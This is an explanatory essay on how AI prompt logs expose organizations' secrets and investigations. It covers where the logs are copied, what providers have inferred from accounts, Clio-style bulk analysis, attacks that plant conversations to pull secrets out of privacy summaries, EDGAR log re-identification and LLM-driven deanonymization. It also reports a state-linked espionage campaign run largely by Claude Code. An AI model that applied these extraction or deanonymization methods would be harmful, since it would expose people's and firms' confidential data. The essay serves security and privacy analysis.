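# Prompt logs as an intelligence and counterintelligence exposure for organizations that use AI

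## What is a prompt log, who holds copies, and who would want them?

A prompt log is a record of what people and software send to an AI model and what the model sends back. The prompt is the content of one request, which can include the typed question, any attached files, earlier turns of the conversation, and instructions that the user usually never sees. The model's reply is called the completion. Most logs also hold metadata, which is data about the request other than its content, such as the account, network address, time, size and model used. The company that runs the model, called the provider, handles the prompt in readable form because a model cannot ordinarily work on encrypted text.

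Organizations use these models for legal drafting, software, purchasing and security work, so the logs together form an ongoing record of what their staff are doing. Email hosts and search engines have held similar records for decades, but a prompt is usually more explicit than a search query because somebody who wants a useful answer explains the problem and pastes in the document.

### From the screen to the model and back

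Suppose a purchasing analyst at a manufacturer pastes a supplier's contract into a chat window and asks how soon the firm could get out of it. The text can be copied before it leaves the laptop. A browser extension with permission to read web pages can take the text from the window before it is encrypted and send it to the extension's maker. If the analyst uses an installed program instead, that program may keep its own copy on the laptop. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, stores session transcripts on the user's disk in plaintext for 30 days by default so that the user can resume old sessions. Anyone who gets into the laptop can read those transcripts.

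The employer's own network may also keep copies. Many companies pass staff traffic through a gateway that inspects it, and some gateways now record prompts. Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI Prompt Logging* describes a product that captures what employees type into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Ordinary administrators see a sanitized version cut off at 2,000 characters, while superusers and data security administrators can open the raw prompt after clicking through a warning. The cut-off affects only the display. Searches and exported spreadsheets include the full text, and the product can forward it to the system where the security team collects its alerts. A prompt that triggers a rule about sensitive data can also produce a separate evidence file. The company could therefore hold the supplier's contract in the prompt log, the alert system and an evidence file before any AI company receives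 it.

Monitoring tools make further copies, mostly of what software agents do. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that administrators can turn on monitoring exports for every employee's coding agent from one settings file. The tool that receives the data may belong to another company. LangWatch, one such tool, replaces passwords and keys with a marker when the data arrives, so the secrets still reach it. An organization that wants to keep the content internal has to turn off content capture on its own machines.

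Some organizations also use a router, an intermediary that passes each request to one of several providers. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes OpenRouter, which advertises more than 600 models at more than 80 hosts and can pick a host by price or speed. A customer that doesn't name the acceptable hosts may not know which company has read the contract. The security firm Dragos planted fake secrets in requests sent through OpenRouter, and somebody later tried to use them.

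How long a provider keeps logs depends on the account. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days by default. It keeps data from consumer accounts for five years if the owner allows training on it, so an employee who does company work on such an account can cause the logs to be kept about sixty times longer. An employee who reports a fault with the feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps that copy for five years as well.

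A customer can also rent the same model through a cloud host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and which company holds which data then depends on the host. Amazon's service encrypts stored data with keys that Amazon manages unless the customer supplies its own, whereas Microsoft's passes requests on to Anthropic's infrastructure. Whichever company runs the model, Claude Code sends only the site's name to Anthropic for a safety check before it fetches a web page, unless someone has switched the check off. That name could be enough to reveal a firm's confidential interest in a takeover target.

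The last copy on the route is in the safety-review store, where a provider puts material that looks like a breach of its rules. Some customers have zero data retention, a setting or contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and completions after answering, subject to stated exceptions. Safety review is one exception, and Anthropic's *Zero data retention* allows the company to keep a flagged session's inputs and outputs for up to two years. The completion then travels back along the same route, and most of the systems that logged the question can also log the answer, which probably quotes the contract.

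Even when a company suspects a leak, it often cannot establish whether a particular document went to a particular AI service, according to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites telemetry from the security vendor Cyberhaven, covering 7 million workers, in which 34.8% of the data submitted to AI tools counted as sensitive. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, so its definition of "sensitive" may be broad, but even half that share would be a lot of material.

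### Why an agent's request holds more than a question

An agent is a program that runs commands, reads files and searches the web on a model's instructions, repeatedly, until a task is finished. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's coding agent Codex puts into each request. Bolin's sample task is a seven-word request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before those seven words, Codex adds its standing instructions, a list of the tools the agent may use (including any that the organization has connected), its permissions, any standing notes from the user, and the folder it is working in. The folder path in the example contains Bolin's username, and in a company it might contain a product's code name.

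The model then returns a command to print the README file, Codex runs it on the user's machine, and the next request sends the file's contents to the provider, along with everything in the previous request. A single task can involve hundreds of such steps, and Bolin concedes that the total amount sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. If each step adds one unit of new text, a task of *n* steps sends *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units in all, so a hundred steps send 5,050 units, of which only 100 are new. A log that stores each request in full would contain a hundred copies of the first file.

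After the employee's seven words, the model chose most of what went into the log, which might include source code, a customer table or a configuration file with a password in it. Early versions of Codex handled very long sessions by having the model write a summary of the work so far, which then went into later prompts. A reader of the log would want to find that summary first. Agents that run on the provider's machines give the provider even more data. When a developer uses the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic copies the whole code repository to a virtual machine that it manages.

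### Two kinds of exposure

Prompt logs can hurt an organization in two ways, and the difference affects who counts as a dangerous reader.

Intelligence exposure means others learn the organization's plans, methods or secrets. The purchasing analyst's question is a small example. If the supplier saw it, the supplier would know its customer was thinking of leaving and negotiate accordingly.

Counterintelligence exposure means that others learn what the organization suspects or is investigating, who its people and sources are, or where its defences are weak. Suppose the same manufacturer believes that one of its engineers is passing drawings to a rival. An investigator gives a model six weeks of door-badge records and asks which of the engineer's late visits look unusual. The records would be of little interest to a thief, but anyone who read the question would learn that there is an investigation,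 whom it concerns and how far it has got. If the engineer found out, they could stop, destroy evidence or blame somebody else.

Governments protect both sorts of information. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which set the rules for classifying US national security information, allows officials to classify military plans, technological matters, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities of systems and installations.

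### Who might be looking

The possible observers differ a good deal in what they can see.

| Observer | What it can see | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | All prompts and completions it processes for the customer, with metadata | Contract terms, retention periods, its own internal rules |
| A provider's employee | Whatever that person's permissions open, for instance flagged sessions or support cases | Access controls, and the chance of getting caught |
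| Intruder | Everything in the store it breaks into, as far back as retention reaches | The security of the weakest copy |
| State with legal powers | Whatever a company within its reach has kept | Jurisdiction and legal procedure |
| Network observer | The size, timing and destination of encrypted messages, but no text | Encryption |
| Competitor | Nothing by right; it needs a leak, a theft, a seller or a talkative insider | The law, and lack of access |
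| The organization's own administrators | Gateway and monitoring logs, in some cases the raw prompts of senior staff | Role-based permissions |

One party can fill more than one of these roles. A provider may sell products that compete with its customer's, and a state may be the intruder. Rašić warns that a host behind a router might resell what it receives, in which case a competitor could simply buy it.

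The organization's own administrators are easy to overlook as readers of prompt logs. They add little intelligence exposure, since they work for the firm and could learn its plans in other ways. But they may be the most dangerous readers for counterintelligence, because the person under investigation could be an administrator or a friend of one. If a gateway lets a few privileged staff search everyone's prompts, they can search the investigators' prompts too. Palo Alto Networks also notes that its product writes no audit entry when somebody turns prompt analysis on or off.

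### Harmless one by one

Leaked material can be unremarkable, as a case from the US government shows. On January 27, 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA helps defend government agencies and critical infrastructure against attack. Four anonymous officials said that none of the files was classified, according to the part of the story in ThreatBeat's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version*. Some were marked "for official use only", a label the government puts on sensitive material not meant for release. Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT while CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked it for other employees.

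CISA described the permitted use as "short-term and limited", and the department held an internal review. On February 5, Grassley (2026), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala asking for a list of the documents, the findings of the review, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reports that the department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters later that month. None of these accounts describes an outsider reading the files.

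If nothing was classified, perhaps no single document did any harm. But contracting documents may show what an agency buys, from whom and for which systems, and many of them together could reveal something about its defences. Combining individually harmless items into a sensitive picture is called aggregation.

US classification rules let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. Under section 1.7(e) of Obama's 2009 order, the compilation must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. Those standards require an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the same wording from an earlier order and reports that the Navy had told its classifiers to give compilations more attention.

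Suppose one employee at the manufacturer asks how to leave a supply contract, another asks about the import duty on metal castings from Mexico, and a third asks for a polite notice to the landlord of a plant in Ohio. No prompt mentions moving production abroad, but someone who read all three would guess it. The "additional relationship" is that the three prompts belong to one plan.

Intelligence agencies call this reasoning the mosaic theory. The FBI once tested it in "Operation Mosaic", which its director, William Webster, described in 1982. According to the opinion in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, published on FindLaw, Webster reviewed how innocuous records released under the Freedom of Information Act could be combined with later releases, or with what the requester already knew, to expose sensitive FBI sources. Documents that officials had cleared one at a time could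 therefore create a counterintelligence exposure.

Even so, the theory has a bad reputation, and partly deserves it. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, examined its use in court in a 2005 article, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. In the abstract, reprinted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and invite abuse. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen said the argument could stretch to "pretty much anything". The worst example, in Pozen's view, was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the court let the government use the theory to close a whole category of deportation hearings without looking at the individual cases. At the time of the interview, the argument had failed in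 only one Freedom of Information case, when a court ordered the release of summary statistics on a type of search warrant. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

The warning also applies to prompt logs. A security office could ban every AI tool on the ground that any prompt might be the piece of information an adversary is missing, and no employee could prove otherwise. The conditions in section 1.7(e) are a reasonable guard against that, even for a company that classifies nothing. Anyone who claims that a set of prompts is dangerous should be able to name the relationship it reveals and the damage that would follow.

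A provider's prompt log is already collected, in date order and sorted by account, whereas someone seeking the records Pozen wrote about has to guess which ones exist and collect them over years through Freedom of Information requests. The dangers of a prompt log are also easier to check, because an organization can have someone list what its own log appears to reveal and compare that list with what staff were actually doing.

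## What can a provider learn about an organization from its prompts?

OpenAI has made roughly that comparison for one account, without a request from the organization behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom the company links to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly did routine office work, pasting in periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, and asking the model to polish the writing.

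The reports gave OpenAI a fairly detailed picture of the organization. One draft gave the number of operators in the user's province as 300, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere, so OpenAI concluded that at least hundreds of people do this work across China. The user referred to more than 100 tactics, from filing bogus complaints against dissidents' accounts to putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. The reports named targets, including Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. One monthly report listed AI models that the provincial teams had tried on their own machines, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. By the user's count, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts got more than 300 shares or comments.

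In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT for help with a six-part plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish another status report, which described a campaign against Takaichi that was already under way and broadly followed the plan. Although ChatGPT hadn't helped with the planning, OpenAI still learned from the prompts what the plan was and that it had gone ahead.

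Investigators then looked for public traces of the campaign. The status report mentioned a hashtag, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, many of them from newly opened accounts. The phrase is good evidence because few people would come up with it independently. One X account that used the hashtag in November had previously posted only on a few days in January, when it insulted Teacher Li and Safeguard Defenders, so the same operators probably ran both campaigns. Another prompt mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and the same words appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to a Chinese influence network in 2024. The user also described faking the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, and fake obituaries of Jie had spread online in August 2023.

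Much remains unconfirmed. Only the social media platforms could say whether the unit filed thousands of false complaints, and OpenAI could not check claims about offline activity, such as operators posing as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI doesn't explain how it tied the user to law enforcement. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that there is evidence of only one account. People who write status reports for their superiors also tend to exaggerate, so the claim of 300 operators may be a boast, although the engagement figures certainly aren't. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* quotes OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, as telling reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy".

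### Content and metadata

Nearly everything OpenAI reports about that unit came from content. Metadata can also give an organization away, and Anthropic has relied on it heavily.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. Anthropic learned the targets, the methods and the hackers' cover story, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, from the content of the prompts. But the report's best-known finding, that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, came from the pattern of the traffic. At the peak, thousands of requests arrived at a rate of several per second, faster than anyone can type. The model also received far more data than it produced, which Anthropic took to mean that it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining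 things to a human reader. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, so an investigator had to see many together to recognize an attack. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but publishes no evidence for this, so outsiders can't tell what kind of data the attribution is based on.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) goes further and names the organizations. It accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicit distillation, which here means training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. The companies allegedly collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed this activity to them using network addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Request metadata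 led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap.

The content of the prompts then showed what the labs were trying to build. DeepSeek's accounts asked for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek was probably training its own models to steer away from those subjects. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, Anthropic saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Knowing what a rival is working on and how quickly it reacts would be valuable to most companies.

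Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these labs and uses the same post to argue for chip export controls. Its claim that it could identify the labs is still plausible. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale with accounts that wrote emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The content was in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, and the metadata showed that the users were mostly active during mainland business hours.

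An ordinary customer who uses a real name is much easier to study. If a retailer runs its customer-service chatbot on a rented model, the number of requests roughly follows the number of shoppers. The FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, warned in January 2024 that companies selling access to models might infer their customers' scale and "precise growth trajectories" this way.

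A provider may also learn about organizations that never chose to use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been quietly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and showing those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic found that the relayed material included the full specifications, organizational structure and strategic objectives of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. An IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency had exposed live credentials for a government database. A user Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military had loaded surveillance data, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, to ask whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

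### Reading millions of conversations

In all these cases, investigators had a reason to look at particular accounts. Nobody could read everything a large provider receives, but models can now do most of the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. It works in five steps:

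1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means puts answers with similar numbers into the same group, or cluster.
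4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
5. The system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a further model removes any summary that still seems to contain private information. The rest go into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A person spending one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category.

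Tamkin and colleagues treat anything that could identify a 15-person business as private, and they exclude business customers from their published usage figures. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, however, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Those runs also include some traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude. Only a small number of authorized staff have access, and certain accounts are exempt, including those of trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements. The provider therefore decides when the privacy protections apply.

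The question in the first step is also easy to change. In 2026, Anthropic, which has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, let three outside research groups write their own questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations per group. The groups saw only the grouped results, but a provider with the raw logs could ask whether each conversation concerns an unannounced product and sort the answers by customer. Anthropic already summarizes activity by account when it investigates abuse, and it did so for 832 banned accounts in a study of cyber misuse. A similar summary of a law firm's account would be useful to the opposing side in a case.

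A provider's inferences about an organization might be inaccurate. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the models can invent details or miss sarcasm, and that Clio is bad at finding a rare event that appears in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that if a question demands an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even where nothing in the text supports it. A provider that asked "What secret plan does this suggest?" would therefore get a great many plans that Claude had made up.

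### Whether the summaries leak

A provider has the logs, so its staff can learn an organization's secrets without a leak. Summaries of the logs matter because providers share them more widely than the logs themselves, both with researchers and in publications. Anyone could then read a secret that remains in a summary.

Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Tests by others have been less reassuring, though each has limits. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognizable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations and checked whether they appeared in the summaries. When the summaries quoted from the conversations, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. None appeared once Mehta published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or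 a planted string. These safeguards also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The result mostly shows the risk of quoting from conversations, which Clio is not designed to do.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines. Their attacker plants conversations in the data, then reads the published summaries to try to learn a particular person's illness from an invented medical chat. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could name the disease in up to 65% of cases and almost never named the wrong one. The 65% comes from a version running on Qwen models, and the figure was 17% with Anthropic's models, for which Clio's instructions were written. The attack was also less successful on larger samples. With five symptoms known, its success rate against Anthropic's models fell from 26% among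 1,000 chats to 2% among 100,000.

In one experiment, Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 coding requests that each contained a company's name and an API key, a password that lets one program use another. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered the key from 56% of them. The attack was probably easier because the requests insisted that the key appear unchanged and were mixed with only 1,000 other chats. The failure of the last safeguard should worry providers more. In the medical tests, the model that checks summaries for private information approved all 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. Summaries protected by differential privacy, a formal mathematical guarantee, resisted the attack better but were less useful.

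Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because it announces the sampling period only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand. Based on the published numbers, an attacker has poor odds against a sample of 250,000 but better odds against a small one.

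Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone in the data from its 2026 pilot. The team identified no users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In its rules for the exercise, Anthropic counted "organizational disclosure" as a harm and gave the example of a recognizable company's unannounced product plans. But the pilot contained no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the audit provides little evidence about business accounts and could have found only those company secrets that employees had typed into personal accounts.

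### Five harmless prompts

None of these tests measures how much someone could learn by putting a company's prompts together. An invented example gives an idea of the arithmetic. Five employees of a firm that makes industrial pumps each ask a model for something:

- A treasury analyst wants to know how banks price short-term loans.
- A paralegal wants a standard confidentiality agreement cut to two pages.
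- An IT manager asks how long it takes to move 400 mailboxes to a new domain.
- Someone in personnel asks how to combine two payroll systems.
- An assistant needs a hotel for six people near a town where the firm has no office.

Assume that 1% of such firms are planning to buy another company, and that each of these prompts is four times as likely to come from a firm that is planning a purchase as from one that isn't. The starting odds are 1 to 99. Each prompt multiplies the odds by four, provided that the prompts are independent, meaning that among firms of either kind, seeing one prompt makes the others no more or less likely. The odds after five prompts are therefore

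4⁵ × (1/99) = 1,024/99 ≈ 10.3,

which is a probability of about 91%. One prompt alone would have raised it from 1% to only about 4%.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the prompts are independent. If the firm is only opening a branch in that town, it also needs the hotel rooms and perhaps the mailboxes and the payroll change, so those three prompts might be worth little more than one. If the five amount to only three independent signals, the odds are 4³/99, or 64 to 99, and the probability is about 39%. An analyst who forgot this would be far too confident. Even so, 39% would be very useful to someone who wanted to buy shares in the likely target while other investors were working with 1%.

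The method would also miss most acquisitions. Suppose each prompt turns up at 40% of the firms planning a purchase and at 10% of the others. If 1,000 of 100,000 firms were planning one, only about ten of them would show all five prompts, as would about one of the other firms. The analyst would be right about ten times in eleven but would miss the other 990 firms planning a purchase. Nobody outside a provider could easily work out that each prompt is four times as common at firms planning a purchase, but a provider could if it kept its logs long enough to see which customers later announced a deal.

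### What providers are known to have done

Suppliers' staff have read clients' usage data before. Bloomberg runs a news service and sells terminals that banks use for market data and messages. In May 2013 the *New York Post* reported that Goldman Sachs had complained about a Bloomberg reporter who asked whether a Goldman partner had left the bank and mentioned that the partner hadn't logged in to the terminal lately. A login date, seen without any break-in, was enough to suggest that a senior banker had left. Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, Matthew Winkler, apologized and acknowledged that reporters had long been able to see customers' login histories, how often they used broad types of function, and their inquiries to the help desk. Reporters couldn't see which securities a customer had looked up. Bloomberg withdrew the access.

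No comparable case involving an AI provider and a law-abiding customer has become public. The known cases all come from investigations of abuse, and there are reasons to doubt how far they apply to an ordinary company.

The Chinese police user wrote down an unusual amount. Most prompts contain less detail than a monthly status report, and providers publish their most striking cases (Anthropic says the ones in its September report aren't typical). But this wasn't the only such user in OpenAI's report. A scam operation in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned and the sum to extract. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, pasted in plans for influence campaigns in Africa with an annual budget of up to $600,000. People who use a chatbot for office work will paste in office documents, and coding agents send files to the provider automatically.

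It also matters that the investigators were looking for abuse, because providers have trained their detection systems to find hacking and fraud, and a search for trade secrets would need different systems. I don't think this is very reassuring, since Clio's question is easy to change.

 Anthropic's investigators were looking for illicit distillation when they came across the Chinese company's AI strategy, and they understood what it was.

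Promises to customers are a stronger safeguard. Anthropic says that, at least in general research, Clio's insights cover only broad patterns and never a specific customer's behaviour. The FTC has warned that model companies may be liable if they break their privacy commitments. A contract that forbids a provider from using prompts for its own purposes gives an honest provider a reason to restrict access and an injured customer grounds to sue. But it doesn't make the logs any harder to read, and it usually still allows safety monitoring.

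Customers would also struggle to notice a breach. Goldman found out about Bloomberg because a reporter mentioned the login record to the bank. If a provider's employee read a client's prompts and kept quiet, the client would see no trace of it.

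## Can logs with the names removed be traced back to an organization?

Logs that leave a provider lawfully usually have the names removed first. For example, a US court ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million ChatGPT conversations in de-identified form. Re-identification means working out whom such a record concerns despite the missing names. Most research on it deals with individuals. The best evidence about organizations comes from an older kind of log, a US regulator's record of who downloaded companies' financial accounts.

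### The SEC's download logs

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them on a website called EDGAR. For each download, the web server recorded the time, the document and the reader's network address. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame requested these records under the Freedom of Information Act in 2013, and the SEC then began posting them online. According to the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), the first release covers January 2003 to June 2017.

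The SEC tried to protect readers by hiding part of their network addresses. A traditional network address consists of four numbers between 0 and 255. According to the SEC's list of variables, the files show the first three and replace the fourth with three letters. The same number always gets the same letters, so that researchers can still tell one reader from another.

Replacing the last number of each address with a code wasn't enough to hide an organization. A large organization often holds all 256 addresses that share the same first three numbers, and then those three numbers identify it. The codes also never changed, so anyone who worked out a code in one file could read it in all the others. Chen, Cohen and colleagues published the complete key in *IQ from IP* (2020).

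The researchers wanted to know how professional investors decide what to research. After decoding the addresses, they had research assistants match the names of the 2,000 largest institutional investors against a commercial database that links addresses to organizations. They found 779 of these investors in the logs, including Fidelity, Vanguard, Goldman Sachs and Berkshire Hathaway. In an average quarter they could follow only about 70, partly because addresses change. They then looked at who had downloaded insider trading filings, the forms in which executives and directors report dealing in their own company's shares.

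Each investor watched a small and stable set of companies, so even an old log was a good guide to what the investor would look at next. In any one quarter, an institution had a 4.8% chance of downloading an insider filing from a given company in its portfolio. That chance was 41.3 percentage points higher if it had downloaded one from the same company in the previous quarter.

The downloads also helped predict how the traded stocks would perform. Stocks that institutions bought after looking up an insider's purchase beat other stocks institutions bought by about 3% a quarter, adjusted for risk. Stocks they sold after looking up an insider's sale did 1.9% a quarter worse than other stocks they sold. The result for purchases only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, but the evidence for the sales result is stronger.

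A rival probably couldn't have used the public files to copy the trades, because the SEC posted them about six months late and almost half of the trades that followed an insider's lead came within 30 days. But whoever ran the server could have seen the downloads as they happened, just as an AI provider can see its customers' prompts as they arrive.

### Watching the tax inspector

Chen and colleagues' findings are an example of intelligence exposure, and the same logs also created a counterintelligence exposure for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In *IRS Attention*, Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues (2017) counted how often the IRS downloaded each company's annual report between 2004 and 2014, without privileged data from the IRS or the SEC. CFO magazine, which covered an earlier draft, reported that the shortened addresses were enough to identify the IRS.

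In 2006 a new accounting rule made companies publish the reserves they hold in case they lose a tax dispute. A member of the board that wrote the rule said at the time that the IRS already had a far more detailed source. CFO reported that the IRS downloaded a little over 5,000 annual reports in 2006 and 45,000 in 2010, which suggests that it still found the new information useful. In 2010 the IRS began requiring companies to report similar information to it privately, and Bozanic and colleagues found that its interest in the public reports then fell. Companies responded by writing more about tax in those reports. The IRS also paid more attention to companies that were large, profitable and active abroad, and to those with bigger reserves for disputed tax.

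A download doesn't prove that anyone opened an investigation, and Bozanic and colleagues concede that they can't see what the IRS did with the reports. Later work makes the connection more convincing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Double Trouble* (2019) describes a study in which IRS downloads rose in the months after a company corrected its published accounts, unless the correction was due to a simple error. They rose more if the correction involved fraud. Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar (2021), in *Regulatory Enforcement and CEO Race*, heard from tax practitioners who had worked at the IRS that agents commonly download reports as part of their research before the agency decides whom to audit. More downloads were also associated with more audits that companies later disclosed. A company that checked the public logs could therefore have learned, some months late, that the IRS might be considering it for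 an audit.

Kamath and colleagues also report that the IRS downloaded 37 to 40% more from companies with Black chief executives than from similar companies with white ones, although the companies with Black chief executives were no more aggressive about tax. The sample included only 25 such companies. If the pattern is real, outsiders learned something about the agency that its own staff may not have known.

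The SEC's first release also included some downloads by its own staff, and Chen and colleagues mention a 2019 study that used the logs to examine how the SEC monitors companies. A newer release, covering May 2020 to June 2025, leaves out searches from the SEC's own addresses and contains less information about other readers. The SEC says that some of the missing data no longer exists and that the Freedom of Information Act protects some of it from disclosure.

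EDGAR logs record little more than which IP address fetched which document, yet researchers used them to learn what investors were researching and whom the tax authority was looking at. A prompt log contains far more. But the EDGAR studies relied on the addresses, and a provider can delete those from a prompt log before sharing it, leaving a reader with only the text.

### Why a few details are enough

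The evidence about tracing records from their content concerns individuals, not organizations. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites AOL's 2006 release of its search logs as a real incident that showed the danger. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two academic results from the same period and a little later. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had published without names to public IMDb profiles, using only a handful of films per person. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

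The reason is that each detail rules out most of the candidates, and the effects multiply. Imagine that a log could come from any of a million companies. One prompt shows that the author's firm uses a payroll system found at one company in 20. Another mentions a plant in Ohio, which one in 50 has, and another mentions castings from Mexico, which one in 200 buys. If these facts are independent, the number of other companies that would fit all three by chance is about

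1,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 5.

A fourth detail shared by one company in ten would reduce this to 0.5, so the right company would be the only one left more often than not. Real details overlap, so identifying the company would probably take a few more of them.

Rare details narrow the search most. If only one company in a million has a pump project called Heron, that name narrows the field more than the payroll system, the plant and the castings combined. But the searcher also has to find the name linked to the company somewhere else, perhaps in a job advertisement or an engineer's online profile. Similarly, people could be identified from their Netflix ratings because they had also rated films in public. A code name that has never been used outside the company doesn't help an outsider, although a former employee would recognize it at once.

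Lermen and colleagues measured how the chance of identifying someone rises with the number of clues. They split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions into two parts and tried to match the parts by the films mentioned. When they set the method so that 90% of its guesses were right, it correctly matched 3.1% of the users whose two parts had only one film in common and 48.1% of those whose parts shared ten or more.

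### What language models changed

Attacks of this kind used to require either tidy data, such as a table of ratings, or hours of a skilled investigator's time. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from ordinary online posts. As Lermen and colleagues point out, the models used the same clues a good investigator would have noticed, but they were much cheaper to use.

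Lermen and colleagues then automated the remaining steps. In one experiment, they took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and gave wrong names for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

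The method for larger numbers of people has four steps. A model summarizes what each person's posts reveal about them. The system turns the summaries into embeddings, as Clio does, and finds the closest candidates. Another model picks the best match from this shortlist, and a confidence score determines whether the system guesses or abstains.

Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the method correctly identified 45.1% of the people who could be found (its recall), with 99% of its guesses right (its precision). An adaptation of the Netflix attack identified 0.1%. The researchers also split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart, and the method still matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Using only film reviews, it matched 2.8%.

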